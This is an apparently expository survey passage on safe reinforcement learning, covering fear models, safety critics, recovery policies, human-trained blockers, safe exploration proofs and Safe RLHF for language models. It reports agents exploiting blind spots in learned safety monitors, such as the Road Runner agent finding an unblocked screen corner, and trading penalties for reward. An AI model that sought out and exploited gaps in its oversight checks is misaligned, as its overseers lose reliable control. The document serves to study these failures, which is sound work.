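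The number of steps labelled as dangerous made a large difference. In a second problem, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. When the researchers labelled only the last five steps before a failure as dangerous, some agents balanced the pole for millions of steps and others kept dropping it. In the bad runs, the warning came only during those five steps, when it was too late to save the pole. The researchers then labelled the last 20 steps as dangerous instead.

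The fear model had mixed results in three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, it increased the score and reduced the number of lost lives. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary agent never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with the fear model learned to cross. In Seaquest, the fear model raised the score, but the agent lost lives about as often as the ordinary agent did. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a strategy in which losing lives raised its score, which is possible because enough reward can outweigh a penalty on predicted danger.

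They also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in dangerous states, the penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ = 40, the value they used on the hill, and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.4 per step. This assurance is weak when the task requires working close to danger. Their example is a robot barber, which gives the closest shave when the blade is just short of cutting the skin.

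### Rejecting actions above a threshold

A critic can also be used to filter actions. Srinivasan and colleagues' agent samples several candidate actions at each step, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If all of them exceed it, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The threshold applies however large the expected reward is, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty.

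The critic has to learn from failures, so training has two phases. In the first, the agent practises an easier task where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator or on a robot moving slowly. It deliberately tries actions just below the threshold, because these show most clearly where the boundary lies. In the second, it learns the real task with the critic already in place. The designer also has to choose the threshold and the discount factor in the first phase, since testing values on the real task would be unsafe.

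All three tests in the 2020 study used simulators:

- An agent with unsteady movements had to reach a goal across a narrow bridge between two lava pits, or by a longer way round. It fell on 1% of attempts while learning.
- A four-legged robot that had practised running at 0.3 metres per second had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time during learning, and the same robot without a critic fell about three times as often.
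- A robot hand had to turn a cube further than it had in practice. It dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but an agent without a critic performed the task better.

With a threshold of 0.05, the agent took the long way round, and with 0.2 it crossed the bridge between the pits. The designer could state the acceptable risk directly, as with a cost limit.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, every policy in the second phase stays within the threshold. The critic must be exact for every state and action it has experienced. Practice must have covered everything the agent meets later. A safe action must exist in every safe state. Any action that can lead directly to failure must do so with a probability above the threshold. They say they did not impose these assumptions in their experiments. The first two assume away most of the difficulty, because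 an agent that had met every danger in practice would have little left to predict.

### Handing over to a recovery policy

Vetoing an action doesn't tell the agent how to get back to safety. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore train two policies. The task policy pursues only the reward, while the recovery policy tries only to lower the critic's estimate of risk. At each step, the task policy proposes an action, and the robot carries out that action if its estimated risk is below the threshold. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action.

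This arrangement can interfere with the task policy's training. Suppose the task policy proposes driving towards a wall and the recovery policy turns the robot away. If the training data record only the turn, the task policy never learns what happens when it proposes driving towards the wall, and it may keep doing so. The researchers therefore store the proposed action together with the outcome of the recovery. When they left this step out, the robot rarely completed its task.

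The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recordings that the researchers made beforehand, in which they deliberately caused failures. For one simulated navigation task, they placed the agent at various points and steered it into the nearest obstacle, recording 8,000 steps, 455 of them with a violation. The recordings don't need to show how to do the task, so data from other tasks in the same environment would also work.

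The 2020 experiments covered six simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each, and one task on a real surgical robot. The robot had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target, using only camera images, without touching the obstacles around it. The score was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each to avoid dividing by zero. The method scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next-best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the real robot, although the real test had only three runs per method. Most of the other methods used the same critic and recordings, so the gain came mainly from how the robot used the estimate.

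Two agents can get the same score with very different numbers of violations. An agent with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, and so does one with 19 successes and 1 violation. The score also leaves out the collisions that the researchers staged for the recordings, because it covers only the training that came afterward. However, in a task where a robot arm had to pull one block from a group without toppling the others, 1,000 recorded steps worked well in place of the 20,000 they had collected. Performance fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 and was much worse with none.

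In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had correctly detected the danger, but the robot could not respond well enough to avoid it. Thananjeyan and colleagues regard this as encouraging, because a robot that can detect danger could call a human. Zhang and colleagues argue that recovery policies tend to be overcautious and can conflict with the task policy. The task policy moves the agent towards the goal, the recovery policy moves it back, and the agent gets stuck at the edge of the safe region.

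### Learning from a person who intervenes

Saunders and colleagues relied on a person's judgement to stop catastrophic actions before the agent took them. One of the researchers watched an agent play an Atari game, slowed down so that a human could keep up. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the watcher replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a classifier, the Blocker, on the record of which actions the human had stopped. The Blocker took over from the human and supervised the agent from then on.

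"Trial without Error" (Saunders et al., 2017) trains a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate a human who stops an agent's dangerous actions in Atari games. Losing a life in a video game harms nobody, so the paper chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophes. It set the Blocker to err on the side of blocking too much.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
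| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, against 0.005 without supervision |

Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Pong, the Blocker also worked on agents it had not seen in training, including one the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

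Road Runner was harder because a player can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The first version of the Blocker kept deaths low for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to move along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote that chases it. The Blocker apparently did not detect the danger in that unusual position, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an unsupervised agent. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, the average death rate fell by a factor of 20, but not to zero.

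A player could avoid all three catastrophes at the last moment, so the watcher needed no skill at the game. A watcher would need to understand much more to stop a robot from taking the first step towards a distant failure. The watcher must also have time to react, which rules out many fast tasks.

#### What the labour would cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the watching time as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

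In Pong, the watcher took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of such attempts. Multiplying these gives a little over four hours of watching. The agent attempted catastrophes this often only because it was a beginner. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted one about every 100,000 observations. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock, or about 330 eight-hour working days.

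By one estimate, an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, might need 100 million frames to reach every room where it could fall. Supervising it for that long would take an estimated year or more. At the 0.8 seconds per frame that supervision took in Pong, it would take two and a half years without a break.

Later methods try to get more from each intervention. One method, RLIF, is described in *UniIntervene++* (2026) as treating the moment a human takes over as a negative reward, so the human has to recognise trouble but needn't demonstrate a near-perfect way out of it. According to the paper, human-in-the-loop methods still generally leave the operator to watch the robot and decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* proposes a second learning agent that decides when to intervene and what corrective action to take, with the human as a last resort. This reduces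 the human's labour, but the second agent's judgement of danger is again a learned estimate, which can be wrong.

### Why danger estimates go wrong

Failures are rare in most data, so a classifier can be highly accurate while missing all of them. If one observation in 100,000 is catastrophic, a model that labels every observation safe is right 99.999% of the time. Lipton and colleagues avoid this by drawing half of each training batch from dangerous states, but the model's output is then no longer a true probability. Suppose one state in 1,000 is dangerous, and a particular state has features that are equally common among dangerous and safe states. Its true risk is one in 1,000, but a model trained on the balanced batches would estimate it at one half.

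Unfamiliar states cause a different error. A neural network outputs a number for any input, and the number doesn't show whether the network was trained on many similar cases or none. If a robot's critic has learned only about glass cabinets, it may estimate a risk of 0.02 at the top of a staircase, because a staircase looks more like an open floor than a cabinet. Srinivasan and colleagues left such cases to future work.

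The agent also tends to find the critic's mistakes. Suppose the critic correctly rates 49 of 50 candidate actions at a risk of 10%, but rates the last at 1% when its true risk is 60%. An agent that picks at random takes the misjudged action one time in 50, while an agent that always picks the lowest estimate takes it every time. Training has the same effect over a longer period, as with the detector that had a blind spot. The Road Runner agent found its corner of the screen in this way.

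Finally, a skilled agent seldom fails, so its recent experience contains almost no failures. Many deep reinforcement learning methods train on recent experience or on a fixed-size memory that discards the oldest records, so the network gradually loses what it learned from early accidents. Lipton and colleagues point out that even a very large penalty does not prevent this, because once those accidents have left the memory, the agent can drift back to dangerous behavior and have another.

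Saunders and colleagues found that agents playing Pong forgot a danger while they learned other things. Alongside the supervised agents, they trained agents that nobody blocked from entering the forbidden zone, but that received a penalty larger than any possible score when they did. The rate of catastrophes fell and then levelled off above zero. The researchers then took agents that had mastered the game under the Blocker and counted how often they still tried to enter the zone. With learning switched on, they made about 0.012 attempts per episode. Removing the randomness from their choices raised the rate to 0.079, and switching learning off as well brought it to zero. As training continued, the probability an agent gave to a catastrophic action sometimes rose from one in a billion to 0.3.

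### Memory, pessimism and staged failures

The most direct remedies for forgetting keep the knowledge of danger outside the policy that is changing. Lipton and colleagues' fear model stores dangerous states separately and never discards them, which is practical because there are so few. Saunders and colleagues stop training the Blocker before it takes over, so later training can't erase what it has learned.

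Researchers often guard against confident errors by training an ensemble, a set of networks with different random starting points, and comparing their estimates. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two safety critics and use the higher estimate of risk. If one estimates an action's risk at 0.05 and the other at 0.3, the robot uses 0.3. This precaution works when the estimates differ, but two networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake about a place the recordings never showed.

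In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train the critic, which estimates risk, so that it tends to overestimate the danger. If the estimate is always at least as high as the true risk, keeping the estimate below a limit keeps the true risk below it as well. They use this to derive an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure at every round of training, which holds with high probability under the conditions of their proof. They also analyse how this approach slows improvement at the task.

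Pessimism can seriously hurt performance. In Srinivasan and colleagues' cube task, the safety critic made the hand overcautious, and it performed worse than a hand without one. Pessimism can also persist, because an agent that avoids a situation collects no new evidence about it. A very large penalty can keep an inexperienced agent from moving for the same reason.

More recent work tries to make the estimate match the real probability of staying safe. If a walking robot has some chance of falling at every step, it will almost certainly fall eventually from any starting position. A critic without a discount would therefore report a risk of 1 everywhere, which is true but useless for choosing between actions. A discount restores the differences, but the result is no longer a real probability. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, instead estimate how fast the chance of staying safe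 shrinks. After a large number of steps t, that chance is roughly

P(still safe) ≈ k·φ(s)·g^t

where k is a constant, g is a number between 0 and 1 that rates the whole policy, and φ(s) rates the starting state. With g = 0.999, the chance of still being safe shrinks to about 37% of its value over each further 1,000 steps, wherever the robot started. A state with twice the φ of another is twice as likely to lead to a run that is still safe at any late time. The researchers learn both quantities from recorded steps by requiring that the average φ at the next step equal g times the present φ, with φ set to zero after a failure. A version of φ that also takes the action as an input serves as the safety critic.

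One test used a real robot arm that had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without spilling any or hitting anything. The critic learned from 150 successful attempts and 203 failed ones. A separate policy, trained to imitate the recordings, proposed 50 actions at each step, and the critic ranked them. Choosing higher-ranked actions generally made the robot safer and more successful. In one recorded run without the critic's help, the critic's safety estimate fell when the robot gripped the bowl poorly, some time before the almonds spilled.

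The exception was the action that the critic ranked safest, which did worse than those ranked slightly lower. Jang and colleagues explain that the top-ranked action is more likely to be unlike anything in the recordings, so its high score may be an error. The tenth-ranked action worked best, and with that setting the robot outperformed one that had learned only from the successful attempts. Each setting had only 20 trials, so a single spill changed the measured rate by five percentage points. The best rank could well differ on another task.

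Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their method still has two of the older problems. Because the policy and the critic learn together, the critic may overestimate safety in some areas before training stabilizes. The method also depends on recorded failures, and where data are scarce it may not distinguish safe regions from unexplored ones. They suggest drawing on large pretrained models for common-sense knowledge of what is dangerous, so that a robot would need fewer failures of its own, but leave this to future work.

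## Can an agent explore without causing harm?

An agent that learns while in use has to take some actions whose results it doesn't know. Common exploration methods choose an action at random now and then, or treat untried actions as good until the agent learns otherwise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that these methods include nothing to help the agent avoid danger. Safe exploration means trying new actions while keeping harm within a stated limit. This is possible only if the agent already knows something about its surroundings.

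### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

Suppose a robot must press one of two buttons, and it has no information about which one starts a pump and which one causes an explosion. If it presses the left button with probability p, the risk of an explosion is p when the left button is the dangerous one and 1 − p when the right one is. The larger of these is at least one half, so no rule can guarantee a lower risk than a coin toss. With ten buttons, only one of them safe, no rule can guarantee a risk below 90%. A larger penalty for explosions doesn't help, because it makes every button look worse by the same amount.

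Now suppose the robot knows that the left button is safe and earns 1 point per press, but knows nothing about the right one. In one world the right button earns 10 points per press, and in another it explodes and destroys the robot. Pressing the left button gives the same results in both worlds, so the robot can't learn from it which world it is in. A robot that eventually presses the right button is destroyed if the button is explosive, and one that never does misses out on 9 points per press if the button is safe.

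Much reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop that assumption. They consider an agent that is certain to end up acting as well as possible from wherever it finds itself, in any environment that a computer could simulate. They prove that, with probability one, such an agent will either be destroyed or be incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to bring about its own destruction.

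The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. If it gave up on some sequence of actions, it would do badly in an environment that matches all its experience so far but gives the maximum reward forever after one more attempt, and it can't rule that environment out. The proof then bounds the agent's chance of survival. If each attempt at some recurring opportunity destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, that is 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.01% after 10,000. The proof also assumes that the real environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever.

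An agent can escape this result by giving up the guarantee of eventual optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe one that starts with a probability for each possible environment and updates these as it learns. It can choose an action that always earns 0.5, or one that earns 0 up to some unknown step and 1 from then on, with an even chance that this step never comes. At the start, trying the second action once has a value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the first. After a failed try at step 100, the agent puts the chance that the second action will never earn 1 at 102 in 103. Another try now has a value of at most 0.46, so the agent never makes one, even if the action would have earned 1 from step 101. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep exploring.

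### What a designer can supply

Without prior knowledge, safety during learning is "ill-posed", according to Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, because nobody can certify any policy as safe. Designers can provide that knowledge in several forms:

- **A safe starting region**, such as a patch of flat ground that an operator has checked.
- **Smoothness of the danger**, meaning that safety changes by no more than a known amount per metre, so places close to very safe ones are also safe.
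- **A calibrated model**, which predicts a range of outcomes that always includes the true one.
- **A safe backup policy**, which may do the task badly but keeps harm within the limit.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves all exploration to a human mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it almost stops doing so and performs at least as well as the mentor. The mentor only has to avoid dangerous actions, whereas the person who supervised the Atari agents of Saunders and colleagues had to recognise each one. Cohen and colleagues think avoiding danger is easier in complex environments, where a person may steer clear of something dangerous simply because it is unfamiliar. The designer still has to find a mentor who can be trusted not to cause a disaster.

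### Expanding a safe region

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combine a safe starting region with smoothness. Their agent knows where each move leads but not how safe each place is. Every state s has an unknown safety score r(s), which must not fall below a threshold h. The agent repeats four steps:

1. **Predict.** A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a quantity everywhere from measurements at a few places, gives each state an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ. The standard deviation is small near past measurements and large far from them. The agent treats the score as lying between μ − √β·σ and μ + √β·σ, where a larger β means more caution.
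2. **Certify.** A state s counts as safe if some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies l(s′) − L·d(s,s′) ≥ h. Here l is the lower end of the interval, d is the distance between the states, and L is the most that the score can change per unit of distance.
3. **Check the way back.** The agent may enter s only if it can get there in one move from the safe set and then return through certified states.
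4. **Expand.** The agent lists the safe states where a good measurement could certify somewhere new. It travels to the most uncertain of them, takes a measurement and starts again.

Suppose a robot moves along a row of squares one metre apart, and each square's safety score is the firmness of its ground. The threshold is 0, and firmness changes by at most 1 per metre. The robot starts on square 0.

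| Square measured | Firmness interval | Newly certified | Lowest possible firmness of the next square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 1 and 2 | −0.5 (square 3) |
| 2 | 1.3 to 2.3 | 3 | −0.7 (square 4) |
| 3 | 0.4 to 1.4 | none | −0.6 (square 4) |
| 3, after many measurements | 0.85 to 0.95 | none | −0.15 (square 4) |

After its first measurement on square 3, the robot keeps measuring there, because a firmness of 1.4 would be enough to certify square 4 as safe. Once the interval has shrunk to 0.85–0.95, even the upper end is too low to certify square 4, so the robot stops measuring. Square 4 may have a firmness of 0.5 and be safe, but the robot will never visit it or any square beyond it. If a kerb let the robot drop from square 2 to square 3 but not climb back, the third step would also keep it off square 3.

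Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state. With the same probability, after a finite number of measurements it has found every state that any method could certify from the same start, up to a chosen accuracy. For this, β must be at least

β_t = 2B + 300·γ_t·log³(t/δ)

where B limits how rough the safety score can be and γ_t is the most that t measurements could reveal about it. With δ = 0.05 and γ_t = 1, the second term alone is about 8,000 at the first measurement. The interval then extends 90 standard deviations either side of the estimate, and the agent would certify almost nothing.

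In their experiment, the researchers therefore fixed β at 2. They used a map of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, with a hill too steep for a simulated rover to climb and a crater it could not leave. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25. It explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. Without the check that it could get back, the rover soon got stuck. With that check but no slope limit, it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. Without the fourth step, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

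With β = 2, the true score would fall below the lower bound in about 8% of predictions even if the statistical model were exactly right. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the model's settings to get both safety and useful exploration. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover the Mars run, although the run shows that a much less cautious setting can work on one map.

#### A faster version

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, because doubling the number of measurements multiplies the computation by about eight. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces them with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same small amount of computation to update however much data the agent has. The paper proves that the agent stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming known movements, a safe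 starting region and a known L.

They also prove that the final policy is close to the best one within the safe region, but the allowed gap can be large. Averaging over neighbours leaves an error of up to L times the width of the neighbourhood, which more data can't remove. With their settings (L = 0.08, a width of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99), the permitted loss of return is more than 16, out of a maximum of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

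On a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, Murali and colleagues' method had no violations, compared with one for a Gaussian-process method from 2020, and finished exploring in 0.79 seconds instead of 10.73. They also report 1,979 certified safe states against 674, but the grid has only 1,600 squares, a sixth of them unsafe, so the first figure can't be a count of distinct safe squares. The speed advantage is more convincing than the difference in safe states. The researchers reused the value of L from an artificial grid with random scores, and the safety proof holds only if the Martian slopes change as gradually as that value requires.

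### Planning for the worst prediction

The penalty that Thomas and colleagues derive makes every safe action better than every unsafe one, but only for an agent that knows what its actions do. Their theory then considers an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to foresee failures. For each state and action, the model outputs a set of possible next states, written T̂(s,a). Thomas and colleagues call the model calibrated if this set always contains the true next state.

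The agent then computes its Q-values pessimistically:

Q(s,a) = r̃(s,a) + γ · min over s′ in T̂(s,a) of [ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

where r̃ is the reward including the penalty. The agent assumes that the worst state in the set will occur and that it will then choose the best action available. If the model is calibrated, the set includes the truth, so the resulting value is never higher than the true one.

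The theorem also requires that at least one action in the current state have a pessimistic value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more, the lowest value that a safe action can have. The penalty is large enough to keep the true value of every unsafe action below that level. An action's pessimistic value is never higher than its true value, so any action whose pessimistic value reaches the level must be safe, including the action with the highest pessimistic value.

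The condition is hard to meet in unfamiliar states, where a calibrated model has to predict a wide range of outcomes to reliably include the right one. If the range includes a disaster for every action, no action reaches the required level and the theorem gives no assurance. Thomas and colleagues find it plausible that the condition holds in states the agent has already visited.

The algorithm Thomas and colleagues tested differs from this theory. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state, lets the agent practise in imagined sequences of ten steps, and averages over the networks' predictions instead of taking the minimum. Suppose a car can brake or coast past a parked van. Five networks all value braking at 30. Four of them value coasting at 60, but the fifth predicts a collision and values it at −40. An algorithm that took the minimum would value coasting at −40 and brake,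 while the tested algorithm values it at the average, 40, and coasts. They found that averaging worked better, probably because the minimum was too conservative and hampered exploration. As a result, their safety theorem does not apply to the algorithm they tested.

They tested it in 2021 on four simulated robots that had to move forward. Three had to avoid falling over, and the fourth had to avoid touching the ground with its head. They ran each method with five random seeds. Their algorithm matched or beat the returns of four model-free methods with a fraction of the total violations during training. A version without the penalty learned about as efficiently but violated the safety condition more often. When they fixed the penalty by hand, larger values substantially reduced violations but slowed the growth in return. Training began with random actions, so the method did nothing to prevent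 the earliest falls.

The comparison may have favored the new method, which could predict ten steps ahead. The other methods used safety critics, which estimate future risk, and the researchers chose the critics' discount factor from 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. For the hopping robot, they used 0.6 with a risk threshold of 0.3. A failure certain to happen in three steps would then have a risk score of only 0.6³, or about 0.22, so the critic would not have rejected the action leading to it.

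### Backup policies and sampled models

Two methods from 2026 also plan for bad predictions, but they apply this idea to a limit on expected cost. They share several authors, most of them at ETH Zurich.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious backup policy. It assumes that this policy meets the cost limit under every model the agent initially considers possible, and that the true environment is always among those models. Before taking a proposed action, the agent makes a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the backup policy. The estimate includes an extra amount wherever the model is uncertain. If this estimate plus the cost so far is below the limit, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the backup policy's action.

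Suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 12, and we ignore discounting. An action with a predicted future cost of 8 and an uncertainty margin of 3 brings the total to 23, so the agent may take it. In a less familiar state with an uncertainty margin of 7, the same action brings the total to 27, and the backup policy takes over. As the agent collects data, the margin shrinks and the agent needs the backup policy less often.

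The agent learns from imagined episodes that end when the backup policy would take over. The final reward is a cautious estimate of what the backup policy would have earned from there, so the agent learns to avoid triggering the backup policy when it can safely do better.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning. They also bound the regret, the total return lost during learning compared with the best safe policy. The bound grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only the final policy and allowed arbitrarily poor performance during learning.

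In five simulated tasks, they trained the backup policy in a version of the environment with different physics, then let the agent learn in the original. The largest average cost during training stayed within the limit on all five tasks, but each average covered 128 runs, so individual runs could still have exceeded the limit. Their method earned at least as much reward as any other method that kept to the limit. They also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive round three tyres to a goal, making 60 decisions a second. Over five seeds, the car ended with about twice the reward of its starting policy and kept within the cost limit throughout.

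Vignola and colleagues replace the uncertainty charge with a set of M randomly drawn models. A policy is acceptable only if its expected cost is below the limit, by a safety margin, in every one of them. If M is large enough, at least one model is probably close to the truth, so the real cost is also within the limit. The number required is

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − e^(−k)), with k = n·(½B² + φ)

where n is the number of variables in the state, B limits how far the truth can be from the initial model, and φ increases as the required closeness becomes stricter. With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 3, one variable requires 444 models and four require about 1.5 billion. With the 45 numbers that describe the state of their race car, the same values would require about 10⁹⁸. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer models are enough in practice.

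Their agent explores only when it has to. It tries a new safe policy only if that policy would pass through enough uncertain territory to teach it something, and it stops exploring when no such policy is left. They prove that the final policy is nearly as good as any safe policy the agent could have reached from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe ones. Suppose a car's starting policies all steer it past an obstacle on the left. Changing the steering gradually until the car passes on the right would at some point aim it at the obstacle, so the agent may never discover a better route on the right.

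In two simulated balancing tasks, with five seeds each, the method stayed within the limit at every stage and came close to the best possible return. When the researchers enforced the limit only on the average model, the agent broke it in both tasks. On the race car, with three seeds, the full method improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit, while the version that used an average estimate accumulated higher penalties. These comparisons are good evidence that accounting for uncertainty prevents harm, but weaker evidence for the guarantee itself, because the race-car experiments in both studies used small sets of neural networks instead of the statistical models in the proofs.

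### How would anyone know that the assumptions hold?

Each guarantee depends on its assumptions, some of which are easier to check than others. An operator can inspect the starting region and run the backup policy many times before learning begins. Smoothness and calibration are harder to check because they must hold in states the agent has never visited.

The largest change in safety that an agent has measured is only a lower bound on L. In the firmness example, the robot certified square 3 because it assumed that firmness falls by at most 1 per metre. If firmness can fall by 3 at a hidden edge, square 2 could have a true firmness of 1.8 and square 3 a firmness of −1.2. The robot would then drive off the edge even though its calculations were correct.

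Calibration has the same weakness. Engineers can take recorded data that the model didn't train on, count how often the true next state falls within the predicted range, and widen the range if it is too narrow. This tests the model only on situations like those in the recordings. An exploring agent looks for new ones, where an accident may be the first sign that the range is too narrow. Both 2026 race-car experiments measured uncertainty by how much neural networks disagreed, which doesn't reveal a mistake that the networks share, as with pairs of safety critics. Even a mathematical proof about a network's outputs wouldn't show that those outputs match the world.

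A guarantee with δ = 0.05 means that the agent stays safe with a probability of at least 95% if the assumptions are true. The probability δ doesn't include the risk that the assumptions are false, and the guarantee doesn't limit the harm if they are.

Designers can allow for some error by assuming that safety can change more sharply from place to place, or that actions have a wider range of outcomes, but the agent then explores less. If the robot assumed that firmness could fall by 3 per metre, its first measurement would not show that any other square was safe, and it would stay on square 0. The agent also cannot tell how much reward it has missed without entering the states it avoided. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* likewise treats unexplored states as a drawback of any safety guarantee.

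Caution doesn't always reduce exploration, however. In the experiments in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), cautious agents saw more of the environment in each episode because they mostly avoided the accidents that would have ended it early. An agent that started with the correct belief that it had only a 1% chance of slipping into a neighbouring unsafe state probably moved closer to danger than one with a less accurate belief, which would have rejected the same moves as too risky. When the researchers gave the better-informed agent a stricter risk limit, it almost never entered an unsafe state and approached the best possible performance faster than any other agent tested.

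## How are penalties used to train language models?

For a language model, the state is the text so far, rather than a position and speed as it might be for a robot. The text includes the user's request, the model's earlier replies and, if the model is working as an agent on a computer, the commands it has run and their output. The action is what the model produces next, either an answer or a tool call (an instruction to another program, such as one to delete a file). The policy is the model itself, which gives every possible continuation a probability.

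No sensor can detect dangerous medical advice the way a camera can detect a broken glass, so developers usually train a second model to score the language model's outputs for harm. They multiply that score by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. The penalty can be wrong because the second model can misjudge an output.

### Separate scores for help and harm

Developers commonly train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. A difference in scores corresponds to a probability:

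P(people prefer A to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. The language model is then trained to produce answers with high scores.

A single score hides a conflict. If someone asks how to commit a crime, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. A labeller who has to pick one winner must decide which matters more, and labellers decide differently. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgements and treated harm as a cost with a limit. They believe their method was the first to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. Each round has four steps:

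1. The current model writes three to six answers to each prompt. From the second round on, the prompts include some that researchers wrote to provoke harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming.
2. Paid workers mark an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. They also rank pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. The researchers train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.
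4. The language model trains to maximise reward within a limit on average cost, which an adjustable Lagrange multiplier λ enforces.

Workers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

The cost model needs the safety labels because rankings alone can't define a limit. Adding 10 to every cost leaves all the differences unchanged, so the rankings fit equally well wherever the boundary between safe and harmful lies. Dai and colleagues put the boundary at zero by training the cost model C to minimise

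−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁·C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂·C(y₂))

Here y₁ is the more harmful answer in a pair, y₂ is the less harmful one, and s is +1 for an answer labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled safe. The first term pushes the cost of y₁ above that of y₂. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. If a harmful answer has a cost of 2 and a safe one has a cost of −1, the model assigns a probability of 95% to the ranking, 88% to the harmful label and 73% to the safe label.

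Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Very safe answers can then offset harmful ones, just as the delivery robot's slow trips offset its fast ones.

During training, an answer y to a prompt x earns roughly

r(x,y) − λ·c(x,y) − β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

The last term penalizes change from π_ref, the model as it was before this training. If training has raised an answer's probability from 10% to 80%, the logarithm is 2.1, so with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.21 points. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text that people labelled, where the two scoring models are most reliable.

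### What the first version achieved

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that they chose partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers. Human workers judged 53.08% of its answers to the test prompts harmful before training, and 2.45% after three rounds of training. Its helpfulness rating in human comparisons also rose by 364 points on the Elo scale, which corresponds to being preferred to the original model about 89% of the time.

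Each round used new prompts, labels and scoring models, so these figures measure the whole procedure. To test the multiplier separately, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more overemphasized harmlessness, and weights of 0.5 or less overemphasized helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but GPT-4, an OpenAI model used as the judge, still rated the results below those of the adjustable multiplier. But seven widely spaced values are a coarse search. Spoor and colleagues tried 25 in their robot tasks, and the best fixed weight sometimes beat automatic adjustment.

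The cost model classified 96% of test answers correctly in the first round, but only 85% and 86% in the next two, when the prompts included red-teaming attempts. The final harm figures are more trustworthy than these accuracies suggest, because they come from people rather than the cost model. But those people used the same 14 categories, and the method covered only single exchanges, so it could not detect harm that builds up over a conversation in which each answer looks harmless.

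### What later methods change

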